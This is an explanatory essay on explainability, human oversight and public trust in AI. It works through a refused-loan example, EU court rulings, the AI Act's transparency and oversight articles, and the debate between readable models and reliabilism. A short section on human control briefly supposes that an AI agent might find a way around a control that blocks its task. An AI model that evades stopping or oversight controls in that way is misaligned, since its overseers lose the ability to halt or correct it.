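# Explainability, human oversight and public trust in AI

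## What do trust, explanation and human-centric AI mean?

Governments, companies and researchers commonly ask for explainability and human oversight in artificial intelligence (AI). Explainability is the degree to which the people who use a system, or whom it affects, can get an explanation of its outputs. Human oversight means that a person can monitor, reject, override or stop the system. Advocates often defend both by arguing that people will not trust AI without them. This argument conflates whether these measures make people trust AI more with whether they make people trust it when they should. For example, a reassuring explanation could increase people's trust in a bad system. Both questions arise for simple classifiers, which sort cases such as X-rays or loan applications into categories, and for language models, which write text.

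### A refused loan

A woman asks her bank for a loan of €8,000. An AI model trained on the records of past borrowers gives her a credit score of 540, below the 600 the bank usually looks for. A loan officer refuses the loan based on the score.

The officer uses the system and must decide in each case whether to follow its score. The applicant doesn't use the system but bears its consequences. Most of the public will never hear of this model, but as voters and customers they must decide whether to accept this kind of lending. Something that helps one of these groups may be useless to the others, such as a chart on the officer's screen that the applicant cannot see.

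A similar case in Germany reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) as *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them. It also said that the lenders made the actual decisions. The Court observed that lenders generally do not have the details an applicant would need, so OQ could not get an explanation from either SCHUFA or the lender.

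### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Researchers who study trust in AI mostly use one of two older definitions. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about people at work, defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting them to do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which reviews research on systems such as autopilots and factory controllers, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability.

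One of these definitions describes trust as an intention and the other as an attitude, and a person can have one without the other. In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) give the example of a driver who says she trusts her navigation system but stays on her usual road anyway. They reconcile the definitions by placing the attitude before the intention. A person weighs their attitude toward the machine against how things look without its help, then forms an intention, so a driver can think well of the system and still prefer her own route.

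The word "trust" is more useful for the attitude than for the behaviour, as Lee and See explain. Beliefs shape attitudes and attitudes shape intentions, but whether people act on those intentions also depends on circumstances such as workload, time pressure and self-confidence. A researcher who calls the behaviour "trust" cannot tell whether the attitude or one of these other factors produced it.

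Both definitions require vulnerability, meaning that people can trust a system only if they have something to lose by relying on it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with credit scoring. A loan officer who relies on the score risks lending to someone who defaults. The applicant risks being refused a loan she deserves, or paying a higher interest rate on it.

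The phrase about control in the 1995 definition poses a problem for anyone who hopes to build trust through oversight. Mayer and colleagues point out that people can cooperate without trust. For example, an employee may work smoothly with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any harm. Similarly, an applicant who accepts AI scoring only because a court can overturn the result is trusting the court rather than the score.

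Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's advice or output. Trustworthiness is a property of the system or its makers, namely whether they deserve trust, whatever anyone feels about them. In the bank, each of the three can occur alone:

- The officer believes in a score that is in fact poor, but the bank's rules make her assess this kind of loan by hand. She has trust, without reliance or a trustworthy system.
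- The officer suspects, correctly, that the score is poor, and bank policy obliges her to follow it. She relies on it without trusting it, a situation that Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, also describe.
- The score is excellent, and an officer who remembers one bad loan ignores it. The system is trustworthy, and gets neither trust nor reliance.

The applicant can trust or distrust the score, but someone else decides whether to rely on it.

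Trustworthiness is also wider than accuracy. *Update Opacity* (2026) distinguishes it from reliability, which means functioning correctly over time, and notes that European policy adds privacy, accountability, transparency and human oversight. The paper also quotes an international technical standard that defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. The definition doesn't specify whose expectations count, and a bank and its borrowers may well expect different things. Jacovi and colleagues address this by tying trustworthiness to a "contract", an explicit or implicit commitment that the system may or may not be able to fulfil. A credit model might fulfil the contract "predict defaults accurately" but break the contract "do not discriminate by race", so calling it trustworthy is incomplete without saying which contract is meant.

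People also draw on different kinds of evidence when they judge whether to trust. Mayer and colleagues named three grounds for trusting a person: ability, integrity (keeping to acceptable principles) and benevolence (meaning well by the truster). Lee and See later matched these to a machine's performance, process and purpose. For the credit score, that means how well it has predicted defaults, whether it works from suitable data by a suitable method, and what the bank built it to do. An applicant has most reason to hesitate over its purpose, because an accurate and fairly calculated score can still exist to protect the lender's money rather than hers.

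Some philosophers think that all this stretches the word "trust" too far. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) reports a widely held view that trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", and it is disputed whether a machine can supply that factor. A member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, writing in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. This objection has force against slogans, but it is weaker in the loan case, where the makers, the bank and the model can each fail the applicant in ways we can state and check.

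### When trust is warranted

Suppose the officer trusts the score because the software looks expensive. The model may be good, since firms that pay for a polished screen often pay for a good model too, but its quality didn't cause her trust. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if the system's actual trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by measuring how much people trust the system, secretly making it worse (or better), and measuring again. If the officer's trust doesn't change when her bank swaps in a model that guesses at random, her trust was never warranted.

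Lee and See call trust well calibrated when its level matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability, and distrust falls short of it. Many researchers treat "calibrated" and "warranted" as synonyms, but they can differ. If an attractive screen happens to give an officer exactly the right level of trust, that trust is calibrated but not warranted.

It is also not enough for trust to match a system's capability on average. Lee and See add resolution, which is how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to particular functions or moments rather than to the whole system. To see why specificity matters, suppose a model scores 100 salaried applicants and 100 self-employed ones, and is right about 90 of the first group and 10 of the second. Its overall accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss. An officer who knows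 only that figure should ignore the model, but one who knows the pattern can follow it for salaried applicants and disregard it for the self-employed. An explanation that reveals the pattern therefore makes the model more useful, even though its predictions are unchanged. Jacovi and colleagues use a similar case to argue that trusting a model's correctness means being able to anticipate when it will be correct.

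The corresponding errors in behaviour are overreliance, which is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance, which is rejecting right advice. Reliance is appropriate when a person follows right advice and rejects wrong advice because she can tell the difference. An officer who approves whatever a 95%-accurate model recommends will do well on average, but she will also approve all its mistakes. Raees and Papangelis would say that she is merely complying, not relying on the model appropriately. Researchers have formulas that count overreliance and underreliance separately. One common source of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's advice over contrary evidence or one's own better judgement.

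All of these ideas assume that somebody can find out what the right answer was. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have carried calibration well past the settings where this is possible. It suits problems with known options and checkable outcomes much better than the open-ended personal, legal and medical questions that people now bring to language models, where the goals themselves may be unsettled. Even lending is only partly checkable, because the bank learns whether the people it accepts repay, but a refused applicant has no chance to prove the score wrong. If she asks a chatbot whether she should borrow at all, it is hard to say what a correct answer would be, let alone how closely her trust should match the chatbot's record of giving correct answers.

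### What counts as an explanation

In this field, an explanation is information given to a person about why a system produced an output. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) identifies feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples as the most common kinds in decision aids ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). Language models have added two more kinds, both written in ordinary prose.

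| Kind of explanation | What it gives | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How much each input pushed the result up or down | "Missed payments: minus 70 points. Long employment: plus 20." |
| Counterfactual | A change to the inputs that would have changed the result | "Without the missed payments, you would have scored 610 and passed." |
| Similar examples | Past cases that resemble this one | "Of the 20 past borrowers most like you, seven defaulted." |
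| Written rationale | A justification that a language model composes for its answer | "Her income is steady, but recent missed payments suggest that she would struggle with another loan." |
| Displayed reasoning trace | The working text that a language model generates on the way to its answer | "Check income against instalments: acceptable. Check payment history: two missed. That outweighs the steady job, so refuse." |

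Different kinds of explanation suit different people. A counterfactual shows the applicant what to change, while an attribution may be more useful to an officer who suspects a data error. European law leans towards the applicant. In a second credit case, an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that the customer must be able to understand which of her data went into the decision and how. It suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be appropriate, which is effectively a counterfactual. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because hardly anyone could understand it.

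Where an explanation comes from matters as much as its form. Some models are interpretable by design. A bank could score applicants with a short points table. An applicant might start at 590, lose 70 points for missed payments and gain 20 for long employment, for a total of 540. Anyone can redo this sum, which is the whole model. A large neural network is too complex to follow this way, so engineers explain it afterwards with a separate "post-hoc" method. One such method, which Haag describes, alters the inputs and records how the output changes. The resulting explanation describes the model from the outside and may be rough.

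This means an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. A faithful explanation describes what actually produced the output, while a plausible one gives a reason that a sensible person would accept. Suppose the network marked the applicant down mainly for her postcode, but the bank's letter cites her missed payments, and the officer accepts this. The applicant pays every bill on time for a year, applies again, and is refused again. She has spent a year acting on a clear and convincing explanation that left out the main reason for her refusal. The Court's wording in the Austrian case guards against this in principle, because it requires the company to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied".

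An explanation read from a points table is faithful almost automatically. The faithfulness of a post-hoc explanation depends on how good the approximation is. A language model's written rationale is more output, and nothing in how the model generates text guarantees that the stated reasons are the ones that produced its answer. There is somewhat more reason to think a reasoning trace is faithful, since the model generates it before the answer and the answer can depend on it, but the trace may still leave out factors that mattered. Experiments are needed to measure how often that happens.

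### Human-centric AI and the grades of oversight

Human-centric AI is AI that people design and govern to serve human interests and rights, while keeping the power to oversee and correct it. Much of the vocabulary comes from the ethics guidelines that the European Commission's expert group published in 2019. PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight* reproduces a passage in which the group wrote that AI systems should support people's autonomy and decision-making, foster fundamental rights and allow for human oversight. Oversight is therefore only one part of the ideal, since a bank could put a person in charge of every decision and still run a lending system that serves its borrowers badly.

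The usual scheme has three grades of oversight, which AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* puts in plain terms:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** a person approves each decision before it takes effect. The loan officer signs every refusal.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. The bank's software sends out refusals automatically, and a risk manager who sees them jump in one district can suspend it.
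- **Human-in-command:** people govern the system as a whole, including whether to use it. The bank's board decides that AI will score small loans and never mortgages.

These labels are less precise than they seem. In *Human Agency and Oversight*, the expert group defines a human on the loop as someone who can intervene while the system is being designed and monitor it in operation. The group also conceded that involving a person in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable. The EDPS (2026), the European Union's data protection supervisor, wants oversight to be stricter where the risk to people's rights is greater.

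The grade also doesn't show how much the person does. The supervisor's earlier paper, EDPS (2025), defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one human who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. An officer who signs off on every recommendation based on the score is in the loop by the first definition but does not provide oversight by this one.

SCHUFA argued that its scores were only preparation for decisions that lenders made. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse consumers a loan if their score is too low. The CJEU held that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. EU law prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person has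 a right to human intervention and to contest the result.

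## Why are explanation and human oversight said to be needed for public trust?

When governments call for explanation and human oversight, they usually give public trust as a reason, and they expect that trust to lead people to use AI more. But the borrower in the SCHUFA case, who wanted to know how the agency had scored her, had a right to an answer whether or not it would make her trust credit scoring.

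### Where the claim comes from

The US military's research agency, DARPA, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha described its goal in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* as AI systems that users could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage". One intended user was an intelligence analyst whose software recommends activity to investigate and often raises false alarms. An analyst who trusted every alert would waste much of her time, so a good explanation would sometimes have to lower her trust.

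Because of this goal, the researchers had to test explanations on people. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, had already listed the psychology of explanation as a separate topic when he presented the plan to prospective bidders. The evaluation plan compared full explanations, partial explanations and no explanations, and added a standard system that could not produce explanations. Researchers were to measure whether users liked the explanations, understood the system, did their task better and trusted the system appropriately. Letting users correct the system's errors counted only as "extra credit".

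The European Commission's expert group delivered its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in March 2019, after a consultation on a first draft, according to the Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019). The group called "explicability" crucial for building and maintaining users' trust. It also said that without the information explicability provides, people cannot properly contest a decision. This second reason would hold even if explanations had no effect on trust.

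The group listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including transparency and human oversight. *European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a summary from that June, quotes the group's view that the need for explicability depends on context and "the severity of the consequences" of an error. By that standard, a credit model needs more explanation than a film recommender. The group also mentioned measures such as traceability, audits and open communication about what a system can do.

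In May 2019 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The preamble to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls trust "a key enabler of digital transformation" and then, in the same sentence, calls trustworthiness a key factor in AI's adoption. That treats an attitude and a property as if they had the same effect. The standard isn't legally binding, but governments that adhere to it commit themselves politically to three things that matter here:

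- Organisations that build or run AI should provide for human oversight.
- They should tell people affected by an output, in plain terms and "where feasible and useful", what led to it.
- They should give people whom an output harms the information they need to challenge it.

A 2024 revision of the OECD's AI principles added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. It also gave the principle "Human centered values and fairness" a longer title that names human rights and the rule of law, according to *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation*.

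The European Commission linked trust to uptake most explicitly in a 2020 White Paper, which called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI" (quoted in Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023, *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*). The Commission proposed the AI Act a year later, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. One of its aims, restated in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is to promote "the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI". But *Beyond trustworthy AI* criticises the Act for setting no explicit goal for human trust itself. The Act sets requirements for systems and companies, and legislators seem to have assumed that meeting them would produce trust.

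### The argument in four steps

Together, these documents suggest the following argument:

1. Society gets the benefits of AI only if people take it up.
2. People take up AI only if they trust it.
3. People trust what they can understand, contest and correct.
4. Explanation and human oversight let people understand, contest and correct AI.

Policymakers conclude that AI's benefits depend on explanation and oversight, but this doesn't follow from the premises as they stand. The third premise is that people will trust something if they can understand, contest and correct it, whereas the conclusion requires that they trust *only* such things. That is much harder to believe, since airline passengers trust autopilots that they could neither explain nor override. The fourth premise needs an "only" as well, because a long record of good results or a strict regulator might also produce trust.

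The second premise holds best where people can choose not to use a service. Laux and colleagues review an experiment in which Yalcin and colleagues found that US residents trusted an algorithmic judge less than a human one and were less willing to bring a case before it. But citizens often have to use and pay for a public service whether or not they like the AI in it. General support for AI may not depend on trust in its makers either. Laux and colleagues also cite a survey in which Zhang and Dafoe found that Americans' trust in the organisations developing AI did not predict their support for developing it.

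The first premise leaves out the quality of the AI system. If every bank in a country adopted a bad credit model, uptake would be complete but borrowers would be worse off.

The fourth premise does not make clear that different people do the understanding, contesting and correcting. In the loan case, the officer may understand the score, the applicant contests it, and a court or regulator corrects it.

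### Three readings of the claim

The argument is also ambiguous, because trust could "need" these measures in at least three senses, each requiring different evidence.

On the **causal reading**, explanation and oversight make people trust AI. Researchers can test this by providing explanation or oversight to only some people and comparing how much each group trusts the system. The studies of public services that Laux and colleagues review provide more evidence that oversight builds trust than that explanation does. In Japan, Aoki asked people about care plans prepared with the help of AI. More people trusted these plans over plans made without AI when they were told that a human was still involved in the decision. In a study by Kennedy and colleagues on forecasting crime and world events, respondents preferred some involvement by a trained human, but the algorithm's transparency had little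 effect on their trust.

Openness can even reduce trust. When the UK required annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories, the reports seem only to have increased the public's mistrust of scientists and drug companies. Citizens at a design workshop run by Drobotowicz and colleagues demanded explainable public services, but people who want explanations may not trust more after getting them. None of the 33 empirical papers in the review had participants from the EU, which limits their relevance to a European law meant to raise trust.

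DARPA's results also support giving people some control. Turek reported in *Explainable AI (XAI)* in 2021 that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. In research on self-driving cars at the University of California, Berkeley, letting users advise the system through written rules raised their trust significantly more than explanations alone did. The programme's original plan had treated the related ability to correct errors as a bonus.

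On the **epistemic reading**, explanation and oversight give people good reason to trust AI. A rise in trust cannot establish this, because trust might rise just as much for a bad system. Laux and colleagues warn that assuring people there is a human in the loop may raise trust even if that human has little or no effect on the outcome. Such an assurance would satisfy the causal reading but not the epistemic one. Testing the epistemic reading requires comparing people's trust, or their decisions, with how good the system is.

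DARPA's user studies, which had about 12,700 participants, offer some support for the epistemic reading. Turek reported that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. But they improved people's performance only when tasks were hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. In one study, software explained its diagnosis of a collapsed lung by showing radiologists similar scans. The radiologists could then predict the software's answer better than they could predict the condition itself. They had learned about the software, but a doctor also needs to know when its answer is wrong. Philosophers also dispute whether good reasons for trust must include an explanation.

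On the **rights reading**, institutions owe people explanation and oversight whether or not trust follows. Suppose the bank sends the refused applicant an honest letter saying that her postcode counted heavily against her, and she trusts the bank less as a result. The letter failed on the causal reading, but it may have worked on the epistemic reading, since she has learned of a possible flaw in the model. On the rights reading, the bank gave her the explanation it owed her, even though her trust fell.

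Trust experiments therefore can't refute the rights reading, which depends on legal and moral arguments about what people are due and on evidence about whether they can use what they get. An explanation the applicant can't understand doesn't help her contest a decision. The rights reading is also weaker in policy than it sounds, because official texts qualify the right to an explanation. The OECD asks for an account of what led to an output only "where feasible and useful", so an organisation can argue that its model is too complex to explain.

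### What European law requires

The AI Act's main duties concern "high-risk" systems. These are systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit assessment, and AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, which uses it. In the loan case, these might be a software company and the bank.

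Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for the deployer, here the bank, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. They must also describe the oversight measures and, where applicable, any features that help to explain outputs. The article does not prescribe a type of explanation or directly entitle the applicant to anything.

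Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The stated aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Some of the measures may be part of the product, while others are for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
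- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most systems, the Act requires that overseers be *able* to notice and reject errors, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

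Article 86 lets the refused applicant ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The bank might answer that the model scored her at 540, that its officer treated 600 as the minimum, and that recent missed payments were the main ground for refusal. She has this right if the bank deployed a system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure, and based its decision on the output. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

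EU data protection law already provides a similar right for automated decisions. The Court of Justice decided the case of the Austrian phone customer, C-203/22 *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in February 2025. It required the credit agency that assessed her to explain what it actually did with her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a detailed description of every computational step would not be enough. The Court tied this right to her ability to give her own view and contest the decision, so its reasoning rests on individual rights rather than on trust.

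The ruling also limits the trade secrecy defence that SCHUFA had used. A company that relies on this defence must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer gets to see. National law cannot rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret.

| Duty | Who owes it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
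| Article 13: information for use | Provider, to the deployer | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Article 14: human oversight | Provider, through design, with measures for the deployer to carry out | The same dates as Article 13 |
| Article 86: explanation of a decision | Deployer, to the person affected | 2 August 2026 in the original timetable; uncertain in practice until December 2027 |
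| Data protection law: explanation of an automated decision | The organisation responsible for the automated processing, to the person affected | Already applies |

The later dates come from amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law firm DAC Beachcroft sets out the two new deadlines. The delay for credit models is 16 months. The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

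The status of Article 86 is less clear. Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives the original date of 2 August 2026. But the right exists only for decisions based on high-risk systems, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that the amendments postponed the legal framework for those systems. A bank could therefore argue in late 2026 that an applicant cannot use Article 86 yet. The applicant would then have to rely on data protection law, which may not help if the officer made a real decision of her own.

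The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 13 and 14. However, the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows the Commission to limit the duties in these articles for some regulated products if other EU law protects people at least as well. It also softens a general duty on AI literacy, so companies must now support their staff in learning about AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

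### Human control over the model itself

A company could also write a code of conduct for its own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and task completion. The models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

Such a code would address whether a capable model interferes with being stopped. Article 14 calls for a way to stop the system but is largely written as if the stop will work. This gap hardly matters for software that only produces credit scores. It matters more for an AI agent that can take many actions by itself, because the agent might find a way around a control that blocks its task.

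On the epistemic reading, the code would be a reason to trust the developer's models if it worked. It would only be a statement of intent until the developer had trained its models to follow it and tested whether they did. Human control also isn't the same as control by the people a system affects.

### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk

Laux and colleagues object that the AI Act treats "trustworthy" as if it meant "acceptably risky". Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, which they analyse, a high-risk system had to pass an assessment before sale to ensure its trustworthiness, and the remaining risks had to be "acceptable". In many cases the company that built the system would judge this itself. If an outside body assessed the system, the company could choose that body and would pay its fee, which would give the assessor a reason to be lenient.

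They see two problems with this. Experts and citizens may disagree about which risks are acceptable, and the proposal gave the decision to the experts. Trustworthiness also has to be earned and maintained over time, through checks, communication and accountability, so no one can know enough to label a system trustworthy before it reaches the market. If people believe the label anyway, their trust may not match how trustworthy the system is.

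Hardly anyone can assess an AI system for themselves. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* (Ho and Caals, 2024) describes the Act as a way of dividing that work among companies, users and public authorities. The Act's risk classes and requirements serve as "proxies of trustworthiness", signs that people can go by when they cannot inspect the system. On this view, people trust the whole arrangement, and explainability is only one of the conditions that can support that trust. Patients similarly rely on medicines without reading the trial data. The final Act also gives affected people a right to an explanation, which the 2021 proposal lacked, and requires providers to keep monitoring high-risk systems after sale.

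This reply is convincing about the need for proxies, but it doesn't show that these proxies are good. Ho and Caals themselves observe that a patient may find a hospital's procedures complete and up to date and still not trust it, because she doubts the staff will follow them. A borrower could have the same doubt about the AI Act, since the company that builds a credit model will normally carry out the required assessment itself.

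## Can trust be justified without an explanation?

On the epistemic reading, explanation gives people good reason to trust AI. Few philosophers deny that it sometimes does, but they disagree about whether people can also have good reason to trust a system that nobody can explain, such as a large neural network with an excellent record. If people can, the claim that trust needs explanation is false on this reading.

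### What readable models let people check

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for models that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she objects to post-hoc explanation because it adds a second model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation could replace the original, so every such explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases misdescribes it in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

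Even a model that makes the same predictions as the system it imitates can mislead people about why that system makes them. Many US courts use COMPAS, a commercial system that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't.

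Rudin would rather use a model simple enough to read. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who fits one of these descriptions, and no arrest for everyone else:

- a man aged 18 to 20;
- a person aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
- a person of any age with more than three prior offences.

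COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of entries at random, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130). A defendant can check the three rules against his own record in a minute. A judge can also see what the rules leave out, whereas Rudin suspects that many judges don't know COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge.

Reading a model can also reveal faults that ordinary tests miss. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that models trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they had asthma. The models learned this pattern because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A test on more patients from the same hospitals would have shown the same pattern, because those patients received the same care. But a hospital that used such a model to decide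 whom to send home would have put people with asthma in danger.

Rudin's claim that readable models lose little accuracy is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as ages and past offences. It is harder to apply to images, and a model with three rules cannot write a letter, so the argument applies much more to credit scoring than to language models. Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well, but this ban would not cover cases in which the black box performs better.

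### What a track record can justify

The usual counterexamples come from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Trials and experience gave them good reason to use both. By contrast, some convincing explanations led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that this theory was false.

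If a black box finds more tumours than a readable model, choosing the readable one may lead to avoidable deaths. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds to the charge that preferring interpretability is a "lethal prejudice" by pointing out that clinicians may prefer a readable system to a more accurate black box. This preference matters in practice because a tool can't save lives if doctors ignore it, but the preference doesn't show that doctors would be wrong to trust the black box.

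The philosophical theory behind the medical argument is reliabilism. Alvin Goldman held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. He compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine, which makes it more likely that tomorrow's cup will be good too. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, extended the theory to computer simulations, which involve far more steps than a person could check. Under their "computational reliabilism", researchers are justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it. They list four sources of evidence for reliability:

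- **Verification and validation:** engineers check that the program solves its equations correctly and compare its results with measurements.
- **Robustness analysis:** researchers build several different models and see whether they give the same result.
- **History:** the methods have succeeded or failed in earlier projects.
- **Expert knowledge:** specialists judge the model and its results.

Goldman's theory does not require people to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek are stricter and require a researcher who relies on one of these sources to be able to give reasons for trusting it. They admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

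*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies the theory to medical AI and argues that explanations face the same problem, because a post-hoc explanation comes from another algorithm. A doctor who sees a coloured map of the areas that influenced a diagnosis doesn't know how the software drew the map, so she needs a reason to trust the map as well. This is a good argument against post-hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to Rudin's three rules, which anyone can work through by hand.

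In 2021 Ghassemi and colleagues called it a "false hope" that current methods could explain an AI's output for an individual patient. A heat map over a chest X-ray may show that one part of the lung influenced the result, but not whether the model found a sign of pneumonia there or something irrelevant. The doctor is likely to assume that the model relied on whatever she would have looked for herself, so the map gives her little extra justification for believing the diagnosis. Ghassemi and colleagues thought that explanations could still help developers audit a model over many cases. They argued that doctors' confidence should rest instead on thorough testing, including on patients from other hospitals.

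In Rudin's example of the same flaw, the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" in one photograph of a dog looked almost identical to the map for "transverse flute". Rudin concludes that people should replace the black box, whereas Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that they should test it more rigorously.

### Why accuracy is not enough

In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to sort people into criminals and non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original pattern was real.

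Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, denies that we are justified in believing this network's judgments about who is a criminal, though a crude reliabilist would have to say that we are. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, which the network did not use. Durán therefore counts technical performance as only one kind of evidence for reliability. The model must also fit with relevant scientific knowledge and survive debate and testing by scientists and other communities.

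This seems right, but it partly supports the other side. To reject the network on these grounds, a person has to know that it judges people by their faces and have a view on whether faces are relevant. So reliabilists may not need an explanation of each output, but they do need some explanation of the model. Durán and Jongsma even write at one point that transparency is "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) ask how this fits with Durán and Jongsma's claim that reliability does not require transparency.

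### Rare cases, changed conditions and individuals

Suppose that 50 patients in 10,000 have a rare disease. A model that misses all 50 and is right about everyone else is 99.5% accurate but useless for finding the disease. Reliabilists can reply that developers should test the model separately on people who have the disease, but there may be very few of them. A model that misdiagnoses a quarter of such patients would still get ten in a row right about 6% of the time, so a perfect result on ten patients proves little. A specialist who can see that the model uses the right symptoms has evidence that such a small test can't provide.

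In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma accept that reliabilists can add other kinds of evidence, such as estimates of how uncertain the model is about a case. A low-confidence warning would give a doctor a reason to re-examine the case, provided that such warnings are reliable for rare diseases.

Changed conditions are a more serious problem, because a good record can hide them. Véliz and colleagues imagine a model that correctly treats living near a toxic factory as a sign of severe cancer when a scan is unclear. After the factory closes and the danger passes, the model may still rate these patients as severe cases, and some will have surgery they don't need. Doctors may not notice, because a patient who has had a harmless tumour removed looks like one who has been cured. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal the mistake. If the model were readable,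 someone who knew the factory had closed could also spot the outdated postcode rule.

They add that aspirin works the same way from one year to the next, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes a doctor who enters identical details for two similar patients, one before a software update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis isn't necessarily better. Updates can also make doctors and their software perform worse together for a while, because the doctors have learned when to rely on the old version.

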